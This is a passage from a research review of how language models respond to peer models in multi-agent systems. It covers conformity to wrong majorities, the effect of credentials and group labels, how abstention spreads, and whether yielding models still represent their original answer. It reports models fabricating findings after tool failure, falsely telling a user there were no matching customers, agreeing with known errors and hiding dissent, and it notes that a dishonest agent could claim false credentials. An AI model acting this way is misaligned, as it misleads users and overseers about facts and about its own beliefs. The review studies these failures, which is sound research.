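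The models committed 6.5 percent of the time without data and 54.0 percent of the time with a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The panel had to look relevant, since the rate fell to 3.5 percent when the indicators were for a different company.

In a separate experiment on 24 events, Aggarwal replaced the real figures with ones from another date, adjusted to agree with each other. The models committed 24.5 percent of the time when they saw only a few basic figures. A full panel of false data raised that rate about as much as a full panel of real data, to 36.8 percent compared with 37.6 percent.

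The effect varied between models. Three Claude models accounted for most of the change, committing 1.4 percent of the time with the basic figures and 40.3 percent with either full panel. Three other models committed nearly every time regardless of what they saw. Four never committed, although one of those mostly produced output that Aggarwal's program could not read. Models generally committed more often when they saw more indicators. In a test with seven models and cryptocurrency prices, the commitment rate was zero with no indicators, 5.4 percent with two, 32.1 percent with four and 50.0 percent with seven.

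Commitment is a less serious failing here than fabrication, because a model that gives a 54 percent chance has claimed very little. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50 percent, the commitment rate with the full panel in the main experiment fell from 54.0 to 7.5 percent. The panel mainly changed whether the models gave a forecast and had little effect on their stated confidence.

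Aggarwal's results suggest that invented details can be as persuasive as true ones, which matters for peers because models often pass each other figures and notes, especially in a chain. But the experiment doesn't measure conformity, because a panel of indicators does not propose an answer for the model to copy. Its questions also differ from those on which models usually fabricate, since a peer might know a person's birthday but nobody can know next week's share price.

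### Experts and titles

Hu and Qu tested how much the apparent source of an answer matters. They had six small open models answer a question, then showed them six lines that all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| What the model saw | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer | 10.3% |
| Numbered people giving the wrong answer | 57.4% |
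| The wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Named peers who were "fairly sure" of it | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the researchers removed the speakers, so it came mainly from the answer itself. Named peers who said they were "fairly sure" were no less persuasive than a bare statement, but the names and the slight hedge changed together, so one may have offset the other.

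Wrong answers had more influence when they were presented as evidence. Models abandoned 80.4 percent of their correct answers when shown a wrong answer presented as a retrieved reference, about as many as they did with the expert panel. In a separate test with two of the models, the rate was 98.9 percent when a short phrase attributed the wrong answer to a retrieved reference and 52.0 percent when the phrase described the same text as an unrelated random string.

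Hu and Qu conclude that the models mostly treat a stated answer as information, similar to the informational influence that Deutsch and Gerard described in people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) argues that models also yield for social reasons. One of its experiments tests whether models follow a speaker more when given an invented history of other participants endorsing that speaker. But a model could follow the speaker because it takes the endorsements as evidence of reliability, rather than because it seeks the group's approval.

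Expert status increased corrections about as much as it increased harmful revisions. Models corrected 78.4 percent of their wrong answers when the right answer was attributed to an expert panel and 63.1 percent when it was attributed to no one, a difference of 15 points. The difference for harmful revisions was 13 points. When the researchers hid the answer options from two of the models, expert status raised harmful revisions by only 2.1 points, although a wrong answer attributed to no one still overturned 75.4 percent of correct ones. Models fabricate in conditions closer to open questions than to multiple choice, so expert labels may affect fabrication less than the multiple-choice results suggest.

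Job titles had a smaller effect in the experiment by Qu and colleagues, who gave one of six peers a title such as "team leader" or "research director". When the peers disagreed, the title raised harmful revision from 15.6 to 20.6 percent and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7 to 30.4 percent. When all six peers gave the same answer, it raised each rate by only two to three points.

The researchers also had titled peers give one answer and untitled peers give the opposing one. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models became about 30 points more likely to switch to their answer when it was right, and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. However, there were always six peers, so each additional titled peer also meant one fewer peer on the opposing side. Going from one vote to five would probably have persuaded many models without any titles, so the experiment does not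 show how much the titles contributed.

### Peers from the model's own group

A peer's label can affect a model even when the label has nothing to do with expertise. Soffer and colleagues tested this on 12 open models, each facing seven wrong peers. The nine tasks included school science, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line test. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly by itself, and the models had to choose an option. The study therefore measured whether models changed correct answers to wrong ones, not whether they fabricated or abstained.

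Without labels, the models conformed 13.3 percent of the time. The researchers then told the models that they and their peers belonged to groups, using three kinds of label:

| Label | Peers from the model's group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| **Average** | **16.7%** | **7.6%** |

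People show a similar but much stronger pattern. Soffer and colleagues modeled their experiment on a 1990 one by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, in which conformity was 32 percent without group labels, 58 percent when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8 percent when it came from another group.

The blue and green labels had the largest effect overall, although the researchers assigned them arbitrarily. A model that discounts a Green majority resists its wrong answers but could also discount its correct ones. Soffer and colleagues suspect that models learned this habit from human writing about insiders and outsiders. Labeling peers as human, by contrast, had little effect on how often models followed a wrong majority, perhaps because the models assumed that unlabeled participants were human.

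The models conformed less to peers from other model families. They also conformed slightly more to peers from their own, though that increase could be chance. If anything, a disagreeing peer from another family should count for more, because models from the same family are more likely to share errors.

### When one peer gives the right answer

In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. Soffer and colleagues tested this in models by having one of the seven peers answer correctly, without group labels. The ally made no clear difference on average, with conformity at 14.1 percent with one and 13.3 percent without. Five of the 12 models conformed more when they had an ally.

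Adding more allies affected large and small models differently. The table gives conformity on eight of the tasks, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Correct peers out of seven | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models (3–4 billion) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| Medium models (7–14 billion) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Large models (27–72 billion) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

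The large models conformed less with each additional peer that answered correctly. The smaller ones mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the correct peers were near or in the majority, as if they were going by how many peers gave each answer.

When peers had group labels, a correct ally sometimes increased conformity to a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group, conformity was 16.7 percent without an ally and 16.4 percent with an ally from that group, but it rose to 21.4 percent with an ally from the other group. When the majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6 to 5.2 percent. One possible reason is that the only peer with a different answer also had a different label, so the disagreement looked like one between groups and the model sided with its own.

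Safety credentials had a larger effect. The researchers described some peers as having passed a safety audit or received safety training, which has no bearing on whether they can answer a science question. When the prompt did not include the model's own status, conformity rose from 13.3 to 19.6 percent with a credentialed wrong majority and fell to 6.2 percent with an uncredentialed one.

When the model and the wrong majority both had the credential, conformity was 23.5 percent. It rose to 35.8 percent, the highest rate in the study, when one of the seven peers was correct but lacked the credential. The credentials were just a few words in the prompt that the model could not verify, so a faulty or dishonest agent could gain influence by falsely claiming one.

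### Harder tasks and step-by-step reasoning

Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed more on harder tasks. For each model, they ranked the tasks' difficulty by how well the other 11 models had done, and the average correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.48. Larger models tended to conform less, apparently because they could solve more of the questions. A model that is unsure of its answer has better reason to treat its peers' answer as evidence.

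Lucky guesses could explain part of this pattern, since the researchers counted them as solved questions and harder tasks should produce more of them. The researchers also left out every question a model got wrong at first, so they could not test how peers affect a model that starts with a fabricated answer.

Reasoning step by step halved conformity to an unlabeled wrong majority, from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. It also removed most of the effect of group labels. Conformity was 8.1 percent when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6 percent when it came from the other, and neither average differed clearly from the 6.7 percent for an unlabeled majority. An ally from the other group no longer measurably strengthened the majority's influence. The study could not test whether reasoning also made models reject good advice, as it did in Qu's experiment.

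### Why group accuracy may not change

Despite the influence of confidence and identity on models, making them visible to a group's members had little or no clear effect on its performance in three studies. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of three or four models solve logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie or may do either. Letting the models see each other's confidence scores raised the share of characters they identified correctly by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Visible confidence also did not change the outcome for the groups of models that Hu tested in *One Axis, No Brake*. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, hiding the speakers' identities changed accuracy by at most one to two points on three sets of questions.

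These results are compatible with the effects on individual models. When experimenters write the messages, they can make one peer sound certain and another doubtful. Real models usually sound confident whether they are right or wrong, so showing their confidence scores gives the group little new information. Zhu and colleagues had to train models both to state their confidence accurately and to use it.

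Changes to individual answers can also cancel out. Suppose a model and its peer disagree on 40 questions, and each is right on 20 of them. If a confident tone raises the model's chance of adopting its peer's answer from 40 to 60 percent, the model will correct 12 of its wrong answers instead of 8, but it will also give up 12 of its right answers instead of 8. It changes 8 more answers in total, and its accuracy stays the same.

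The models could also check one another on the logic puzzles by testing any proposed solution against the characters' statements. A peer's confidence may have more influence on a question of fact that nobody in the group can check. A study that measures only accuracy would miss the kind of change that Pagadala and colleagues saw in Gemma.

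## What a model does when its peers abstain

A model that follows a peer's "I don't know" abstains too, because the peer has given it no answer to copy. This prevents an error if the model was about to fabricate an answer, but loses a correct answer if the model knew one.

### What "I don't know" can mean

A peer might abstain because the question has no answer, because the peer doesn't know the answer, or because the rules make abstaining acceptable. A model that is 60 percent sure of its answer, assuming the question has one, can illustrate how a rational reader should respond.

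If the question has no answer, as when it asks for the birthday of an invented person, every specific date is wrong. The model should then abstain, however plausible its date seems. But the peer may be mistaken about the question. If the model thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the peer is right, its confidence in its own answer should fall to

0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12,

or 12 percent.

If the peer abstains simply because it doesn't know the answer, the effect depends on how closely its gaps in knowledge match the model's. The model's odds of being right start at 3 to 2. To update them, it should multiply by the rate at which the peer abstains when the model is right, divided by the rate when the model is wrong.

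| Peer | Abstains when the model is right | Abstains when the model is wrong | Model's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Weak | 80% | 90% | 57% |

If a wrong answer loses one point, answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50 percent. The model should therefore withdraw its answer when the strong peer abstains and keep it when the weak one does. If six weak peers abstained independently, its confidence would fall to 43 percent. Six copies of one weak model would mostly abstain on the same questions, so their abstentions should count for little more than one.

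If the peer abstains because the rules allow it, the model's confidence should stay at 60 percent, but its threshold for answering may need to change. A model that had treated an answer as required should now account for the penalty for a wrong answer, which the peer's abstention doesn't reveal. At 60 percent confidence, it should answer if the penalty is one point and abstain if it is three.

A bare "I don't know" doesn't show which case applies. Some abstentions are more informative, and Wen and colleagues list forms ranging from rejecting the question to admitting a lack of knowledge. What the peer did before abstaining also matters. *AgentAbstain*, a 2026 test of when AI agents should hold back, notes that an agent may discover the reason to abstain only by using its tools. An abstention is therefore more informative when the peer searched and found nothing than when it relied only on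 memory.

### Six unsure peers

There appears to be no published experiment in which a model's peers abstain and the model reading their replies is also allowed to abstain. The agents in Yu's network could answer "uncertain", but the published rates don't show whether uncertainty spread.

Qu and colleagues ran the closest test with peers. In one condition, a model answered a multiple-choice question, read planted remarks such as "I cannot decide" from six peers, and answered again. It had to choose an option both times. The table compares how often each model changed its answer in this condition and in one where three peers answered correctly and three incorrectly.

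| Model | Six unsure peers | Six committed peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 31.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.3% | 60.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 39.4% |
| **All four** | **25.3%** | **34.9%** |

The unsure peers proposed no answer, so the models were not conforming when they changed theirs. Many of these changes might have happened without any peers, since the same models also changed answers when Hu and Qu only asked them to double-check. Qu and colleagues had no such control, and they did not report how many of the changes after unsure peers were harmful or beneficial.

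The effect on stated confidence is clearer. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell by an average of 2.93 points when all six peers were unsure, 0.90 when two of the six committed to an answer, and 0.33 when all six did. A fall of three points would take a model from 8 to 5, which the instructions defined as "I think this is right but could easily be wrong". Asking the question again can't explain the difference between conditions, since the models answered twice in every one.

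A model that could abstain might well do so after such a fall in confidence. In the experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, a confident claim had the opposite effect, making some models abstain less. Whether this would help depends on which answers lost the most confidence. If right and wrong answers lost about the same amount, the model would withdraw both. The models may also have only been matching the tone of what they had read.

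### A search tool that reports failure

Better evidence on abstention comes from an experiment that used a search tool instead of peers. A search tool normally returns the closest passages it can find, even if none contains the answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what happens when the tool reports that it found nothing reliable.

The researchers used 557 factual questions and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full collection and once after the researchers had removed the passages containing the answer. In the second case, the search tool either returned passages as usual, though irrelevant ones, or returned a short message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the information. The models could always answer "unknown".

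The table covers the questions whose answers the researchers had removed. Its figures are calculated from each model's published rates. The remaining attempts ended without an answer.

| Models | What the tool returned | Abstained | Wrong | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Irrelevant passages | 24.4% | 64.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Report of failure | 83.7% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
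| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 | Irrelevant passages | 1.4% | 46.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 | Report of failure | 3.2% | 43.4% | 39.0% |

For the first three models, the report prevented about 54 wrong answers per 100 questions and only about three right ones. It prevented so few right answers because these models rarely answered correctly without it.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 treated the tool much like a weak peer, whose ignorance is little evidence of their own. This is reasonable for a model that often remembers the answer. But they gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, so their net score was no better than that of a model that always abstained. The automatic scoring probably marked some correct answers as wrong, so the true result may be a little better. Ideally, they would have answered when they remembered the answer and abstained otherwise, which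 again requires self-knowledge.

An instruction affected Sonnet and Opus more than the tool did. When the system prompt told them to answer "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer, they abstained 17.3 percent of the time. Sonnet gave about six fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and three fewer right ones. Opus gave four fewer wrong answers and about 16 fewer right ones, so the instruction mostly suppressed correct answers from Opus.

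### Wording and visible evidence

The wording of the tool's reply also mattered. These averages are for the two Qwen models and Haiku, again on questions whose answers the researchers had removed.

| What the tool returned | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant passages with a warning that they might not be relevant | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A short code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
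| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, an explanation and a suggestion to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

Adding the explanation to the bare code raised abstention by only four points. Adding the tool's suggestion of what to do made the most difference to Haiku, which abstained 57 percent of the time with the explanation alone and 81 percent with both. Haiku may not reliably treat abstaining as acceptable unless the suggestion presents it that way.

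The warning did little because the passages were still there. When the tool returned passages as usual, 65 percent of the models' wrong answers on these questions copied words from an irrelevant passage. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents using other tools. The agents fabricated results in 38.3 percent of runs when a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, but reported failure in 78.1 percent of runs when the system denied them permission. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise found that fabrication depended mainly on whether the tool signaled that it had failed.

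When a peer abstains, the other peers' answers stay in the conversation. If two peers abstain and a third invents a birthday, the model can still copy that birthday, so the two abstentions may work more like the warning than like the empty list.

Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to use search, abstained in less than 1 percent of cases after its search tool reported failure. It searched more often instead, and in 72 percent of its wrong attempts it described a finding the tool had never returned. After four reports of failure, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true of the Laertes in *Hamlet*, but the model had found nothing. Its training had rewarded only answers that matched the expected one, so answering "unknown" had never earned a reward.

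Chandradevan's experiment differs from peer exposure in three ways. The models were searching for an answer, not reconsidering one they had already given. The tool was also the source they had been told to use, while a peer is just another reader of the question. Most importantly, the tool's reports of failure were always right, because the researchers knew which passages they had removed.

Real detectors of failed searches miss some failures and report others that didn't happen. In one version, a language model judged the passages, and the tool reported failure if the judge rejected them all. For Haiku on HotpotQA, one of the two question sets, this produced a false report in 51.7 percent of attempts at answerable questions, and Haiku's accuracy on those questions fell from 54.0 to 45.3 percent. A peer that abstains too readily could reduce accuracy in a similar way.

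### Sub-agents that give a reason

In some systems, a model does read another model's abstention. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant for online merchants at Shopify. A coordinator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passes each request to a smaller specialized model, called a sub-agent, and writes the final reply from the sub-agent's output.

The sub-agents often produced a database query when they should have abstained. One merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50 years old. The system has no filters for gender or age, but the sub-agent invented a workaround, searching for customers with tags such as "male". It found none, and the coordinator falsely told the merchant that there were no such customers.

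Xie and colleagues trained the sub-agents to abstain for four reasons, and to say which one applied:

- The request is ambiguous. "Customers who might be interested in buying shoes wholesale" doesn't specify what counts as interest.
- The request is clear, but the sub-agent needs more information, such as which products the merchant means.
- The sub-agent lacks the capability, as with gender and age.
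- The coordinator should have sent the request to another sub-agent.

The coordinator's next step depends on the reason. It can ask the merchant to clarify, offer something the system can do, or try another sub-agent. In the example about male customers, the trained sub-agent reported that the filters were unavailable, and the coordinator suggested searching by purchases or location instead.

The share of correct sub-agent outputs, including correct abstentions, rose from 68.5 to 78.9 percent. Listing the four reasons in the prompt without training raised it only to 70.5 percent. Nearly all the improvement came from the sub-agent that builds customer groups, which should have abstained on about a quarter of requests. The sub-agent that analyzes sales data seldom needed to abstain and did not improve.

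To see what the coordinator did with the abstentions, Xie and colleagues had experts judge the final replies to 2,000 real requests. The experts rated 84 percent of the new system's replies as successful, compared with 71.5 percent for the system then in use. They also agreed with 93 percent of the sub-agents' abstentions, but the sub-agents answered 30 percent of the requests on which they should have abstained.

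This is good evidence that a model can use another model's abstention. But the study never compared explained abstentions with unexplained ones, so the gain may have come from stopping bad queries rather than from the explanations. The coordinator also depended on the sub-agent for the merchant's data and had no answer of its own to give up, so it had less reason to ignore an abstention than a peer that might be able to answer on its own.

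### Needless abstention

Models can also abstain on questions they are able to answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false", first with only those two options and then with "unknown" as a third. When "unknown" was available, the models chose it 34.5 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

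The researchers then took the questions on which the models had abstained and removed "unknown" again. The models got about 66 percent of them right, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. If the models knew some of the answers and tossed a coin on the rest, they knew about 32 percent, since

0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66.

Whether these abstentions were a mistake depends on the scoring. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering would have gained an average of 0.32 points per question (0.66 − 0.34). With a three-point penalty, it would have lost an average of 0.36 points per question, so abstaining would have been better.

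Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option itself triggers abstention, because the models chose an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" almost as often as "unknown". But uncertainty may also play a part. One model's response described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", and the models abstained more on problems that took more steps to solve. They also chose "unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer. The results suggest that the models were somewhat unsure and chose whichever option let them avoid answering.

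The models' explanations for abstaining are the more troubling result for peer exposure. When the researchers asked whether the model had been unable to answer or the question had been unanswerable, the models answered that the question was unanswerable in 94.6 to 100 percent of cases. Coming from a peer, this explanation would be the strongest possible reason to abstain, and it would be false. Ling and colleagues warn that multi-model systems may treat such abstentions as real uncertainty.

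Adding "unknown" had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, however, and among the instruction-tuned Gemma models, the larger ones abstained less often on questions they should have answered. But *Dr. No* (2026), a study of questions about images, notes that prompts encouraging abstention lead models to abstain more on answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones.

### When a model copies every abstention

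Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gets 50 right, gets 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. It then sees which questions a peer abstained on and withdraws its own answers to them. A strong peer abstains on 10 of the questions the model got right and 20 of those it got wrong. A weak peer abstains on 30 of the questions the model got right and 20 of those it got wrong.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate | Net score |
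|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 20 |
| After copying the strong peer | 40 | 10 | 50 | 17% | 30 |
| After copying the weak peer | 20 | 10 | 70 | 13% | 10 |

Copying either peer removes the same 20 wrong answers. Copying the weak peer gives the lowest guess rate but the worst net score, because the model also loses 30 right answers. If a study counted only fabrications, the two peers would look equally helpful.

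If one doubt is enough to trigger abstention, adding peers blocks more wrong answers but also more right ones. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) includes a comparison system in which three models review a question and a fourth abstains if any of them expresses doubt. If each reviewer independently doubted 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, the fourth model would withhold 94 percent of the wrong answers but also 27 percent of the right ones.

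In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built a system in which one model proposes an answer and a second either approves it or replaces it with "I don't know". The system works like a model that copies every abstention it sees. They tested it on science questions with images and made about half of the questions unanswerable, for example by covering part of the image. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, calculated from the published rates.

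| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answerable questions, one model | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| 100 answerable questions, two models | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| 100 unanswerable questions, one model | – | 99 | 1 |
| 100 unanswerable questions, two models | – | 17 | 83 |

The second model prevented 82 errors per 100 unanswerable questions, where any specific answer is a fabrication. On the answerable questions, it removed 27 wrong answers and 23 right ones. With GPT-5 in both roles, the second model prevented about 57 errors per 100 unanswerable questions, but right answers fell by about 15 per 100 answerable questions and wrong ones by only about six. A second model therefore helps most when many of the questions have no answer.

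Prompting alone, without peers, produced some of this benefit. When Madhusudhan and colleagues urged Claude Sonnet 4.5 to abstain and warned it about the consequences of wrong answers, its abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 1.2 to 41.7 percent, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 60.7 to 59.7 percent. The same instruction raised GPT-5's abstention on unanswerable questions from 4.9 to 37.2 percent but reduced its accuracy on answerable ones more, from 68.3 to 61.8 percent. A peer's "I don't know" might have a similar effect if it mainly signals that abstaining is acceptable, but nobody seems to have tested this.

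## Whether a model that yields has changed its mind

Suppose a model correctly answers "Madrid", reads three peers who all say "Rome", and then switches to "Rome". If the peers persuaded it, the model is mistaken and the harm is to accuracy, but if it still represents "Rome" as false, it is misreporting and the harm is to honesty. Informational influence would be expected to persuade the model, and normative influence to change only what it says. The difference matters to users because a model that is only going along with its peers still has the right answer and might give it if asked privately.

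### A fact that nobody states

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for traces of the original answer inside the model. They used questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To reach Madrid, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which they call the bridge. The experiment went as follows:

1. The model answered alone. The researchers used only facts for which it got both steps and the full question right, which was 3 to 9 percent of their main collection.
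2. Three planted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". Neither they nor the question mentioned Spain.
3. A moderator asked the model to answer again.
4. Just before the model began its new answer, the researchers checked its internal activity for signs of Spain.

The models knew these facts and had no explicit option to abstain, so the study measured error rather than fabrication.

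A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The *Jacobian lens* turns one layer's numbers into a ranking of words the model is likely to produce. It does this using the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer, which determines the next word. At several layers chosen in advance, Ni and Zou checked whether the bridge ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,000 vocabulary entries, then subtracted the result for an unrelated bridge. A reading of 0.24 means that the rate at which the true bridge made the top 100 was 24 percentage points higher than the rate for the unrelated one.

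The table shows the readings for models that gave in to their peers. For the last two columns, the researchers hid the model's first answer from the transcript.

| Model | Gave in | Bridge reading | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge reading, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
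| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the four models clearly still represented the bridge while giving the peers' answer. All four did when their first answer was hidden, so the representation was not just copied from that answer. Hiding the first answer also made Qwen3.5-4B adopt the peers' answer about eleven times as often.

The signal is fairly faint. When the researchers counted only the top 10 words, the reading was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other three. On the same questions, every model represented the bridge less after giving in than when its peers had agreed with it. The capital-city example is unusual, because only Qwen3.6-27B gave in on such questions, and only 14 times. All four models faced another kind of question, which asked for the country where a person was born, with the city of birth as the bridge.

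Llama's reading of 0.03 doesn't show that its peers had persuaded it. In a separate test, a coordinator told the models what to say regardless of their beliefs, and they nearly always complied. The instruction gave them no reason to change their minds, yet the reading fell from 0.73 to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the others. When someone dictates the answer, a model may not work out its own, so there would be no bridge to find. A reading near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed its mind, though a high reading is still informative.

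Ni and Zou also tried to restore the original answer in models that had given in by adding the pattern for the original bridge to their activity, one layer at a time. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely next word in 41 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19 and 9 percent, a gap that could be chance. Adding the bridge pattern had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the pattern for the original answer itself worked in all four models. Ni and Zou call these results exploratory, partly because they chose the best strength of the intervention afterward.

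The intervention suggests that the Qwen models could still infer Madrid from Spain. It doesn't show that they were withholding that answer, since a strong enough push toward "Spain" might have the same effect on a model that its peers had persuaded.

### From representation to dishonesty

An argument that a yielding model is dishonest needs four premises:

1. The model still represents something that supports its first answer.
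2. It represents the peers' answer as false.
3. That representation is a belief.
4. The model presents the peers' answer as its own view.

Lying would also require an aim to mislead.

The bridge readings support only the claim that part of the original reasoning survives when a model yields. A person who came to believe that Rome is the capital of Spain would still think of Spain on reading the question. Models that yielded also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer (such as Italy), with readings of 0.16 to 0.40 in the two Qwen models and Gemma. This is as consistent with a model being undecided between two answers as with a model concealing its view.

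*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives better evidence that models represent the accepted answer as false. In twelve open models, Pandey found a small set of components that signal that a statement is wrong. The same components were active when a model judged a claim on its own and when a user pressed it to agree with a false one. Switching them off in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreeing with users' errors from 28 to 81 percent, while its factual accuracy stayed about the same (69 and 70 percent). The components overlap with those the models use when instructed to lie. But the pressure came from a user, whom a chat model learns to please, so the result may not hold when the pressure comes from other models.

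Even a signal that means "wrong" may not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that neither carrying information nor representing something is enough for belief. A person who imagines rain represents rain without believing that it is raining. On this account, a belief is distinctive because it is correct only if it is true.

Researchers have suggested more practical tests. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that draw partly on decision theory, in which beliefs help determine what an agent does. By that standard, the bridge is more plausibly part of a belief in the Qwen models, where adding it changed the answer, than in Gemma, where it did not. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ignores the internals and tests whether a single degree of belief, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicts its answers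 to new prompts. It generally does for highly capable models. If a model has yielded, this test would check whether "Rome" also shapes its answers to related questions, such as which river runs through the capital.

Lie detectors can't yet show whether a model that yields has changed its mind. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on ones that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe. Ni and Zou are also cautious, and call what they found a represented premise rather than a belief.

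### Agreement as an implied instruction

A model might also give the peers' answer because it interprets the situation as a request to agree. If a moderator repeats a question after three identical answers, the model may infer that it should give the same one. It would then be playing a role rather than stating its own view.

Ni and Zou's results suggest that models that yielded were probably not just obeying an implied instruction. Their transcript began by stating that each agent gives its own answer. The readings were also higher after a model gave in than when a coordinator dictated the answer (0.85 versus 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 versus 0.04 in Qwen3.6-27B, and 0.24 versus 0.01 in Gemma). However, the two tests used different questions, and an implied instruction may work differently from an explicit one.

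Other studies leave more room for the possibility that models were playing a role rather than changing their minds. In one test in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, models voted on whether to display a banana or an apple after learning that others disagreed with the preference in their prompt. Four of six models yielded more often when their names were on the ballot than when it was anonymous. The names added no information about the fruit, so persuasion can't explain the difference. But the researchers had assigned the preference, and a model that votes for a banana to avoid conflict isn't stating anything false.

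*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports that agents hid their opposition to a group norm 64 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the model. The prompt had assigned them this opposition and told them that they wanted to fit in and that others supported the norm. When the prompt left out the last two details, agents still hid their opposition 52 to 92 percent of the time. However, the scoring counted neutral remarks as conformity, and the agents' private views were still part of a role.

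Readings of a model's internal activity may not distinguish a role from a sincere view. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the detectors failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. But whether the model was playing a part makes no difference to a user who reads only the final answer, because nothing in the answer indicates it.

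### Stated agreement and changed positions

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compared models' stated agreement with how often they changed their answers. Groups of two or three models debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Before each reply, a model received an instruction to seek common ground, one to test the other's position, or neither. With each reply, it also rated its agreement with the peer's message and gave its current answer to the survey question. Its peers did not see the rating or the answer.

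The instructions strongly affected stated agreement. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies but 10 to 19 percent of hostile ones. Yet in two-member debates they switched answers on only 4 to 5 percent of turns, and across all debates 92 to 97 percent of final answers matched the initial ones.

The agreement rating was about the peer's message, not the survey question, so a model could report strong agreement and keep its own answer. In one debate, two models both rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. One criticized the other's reasons but still reported strong agreement. Even without a tone instruction, models strongly agreed with 65 to 92 percent of messages, so most had little reason to switch answers.

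When a peer objected and the model then reported strong agreement, the model switched its answer every time in groups built from one model or one model family, and 55 percent of the time in mixed groups. Each figure rests on 20 turns or fewer, but together they suggest that a model that clearly concedes usually changes its answer too.

The disagreement a model expressed was a poorer guide to whether it changed its answer. When Qian secretly told one model to oppose its peer, the peer's own replies became far more critical, but the share of cases in which it changed its answer rose only from 6.4 to 7.7 percent. The questions had no correct answers, so the study did not measure error or fabrication.

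### Asking again in private

A simple behavioral test is to ask the question again without the peers present. Someone who only went along with the group should return to their first answer, while someone the group persuaded should keep the new one.

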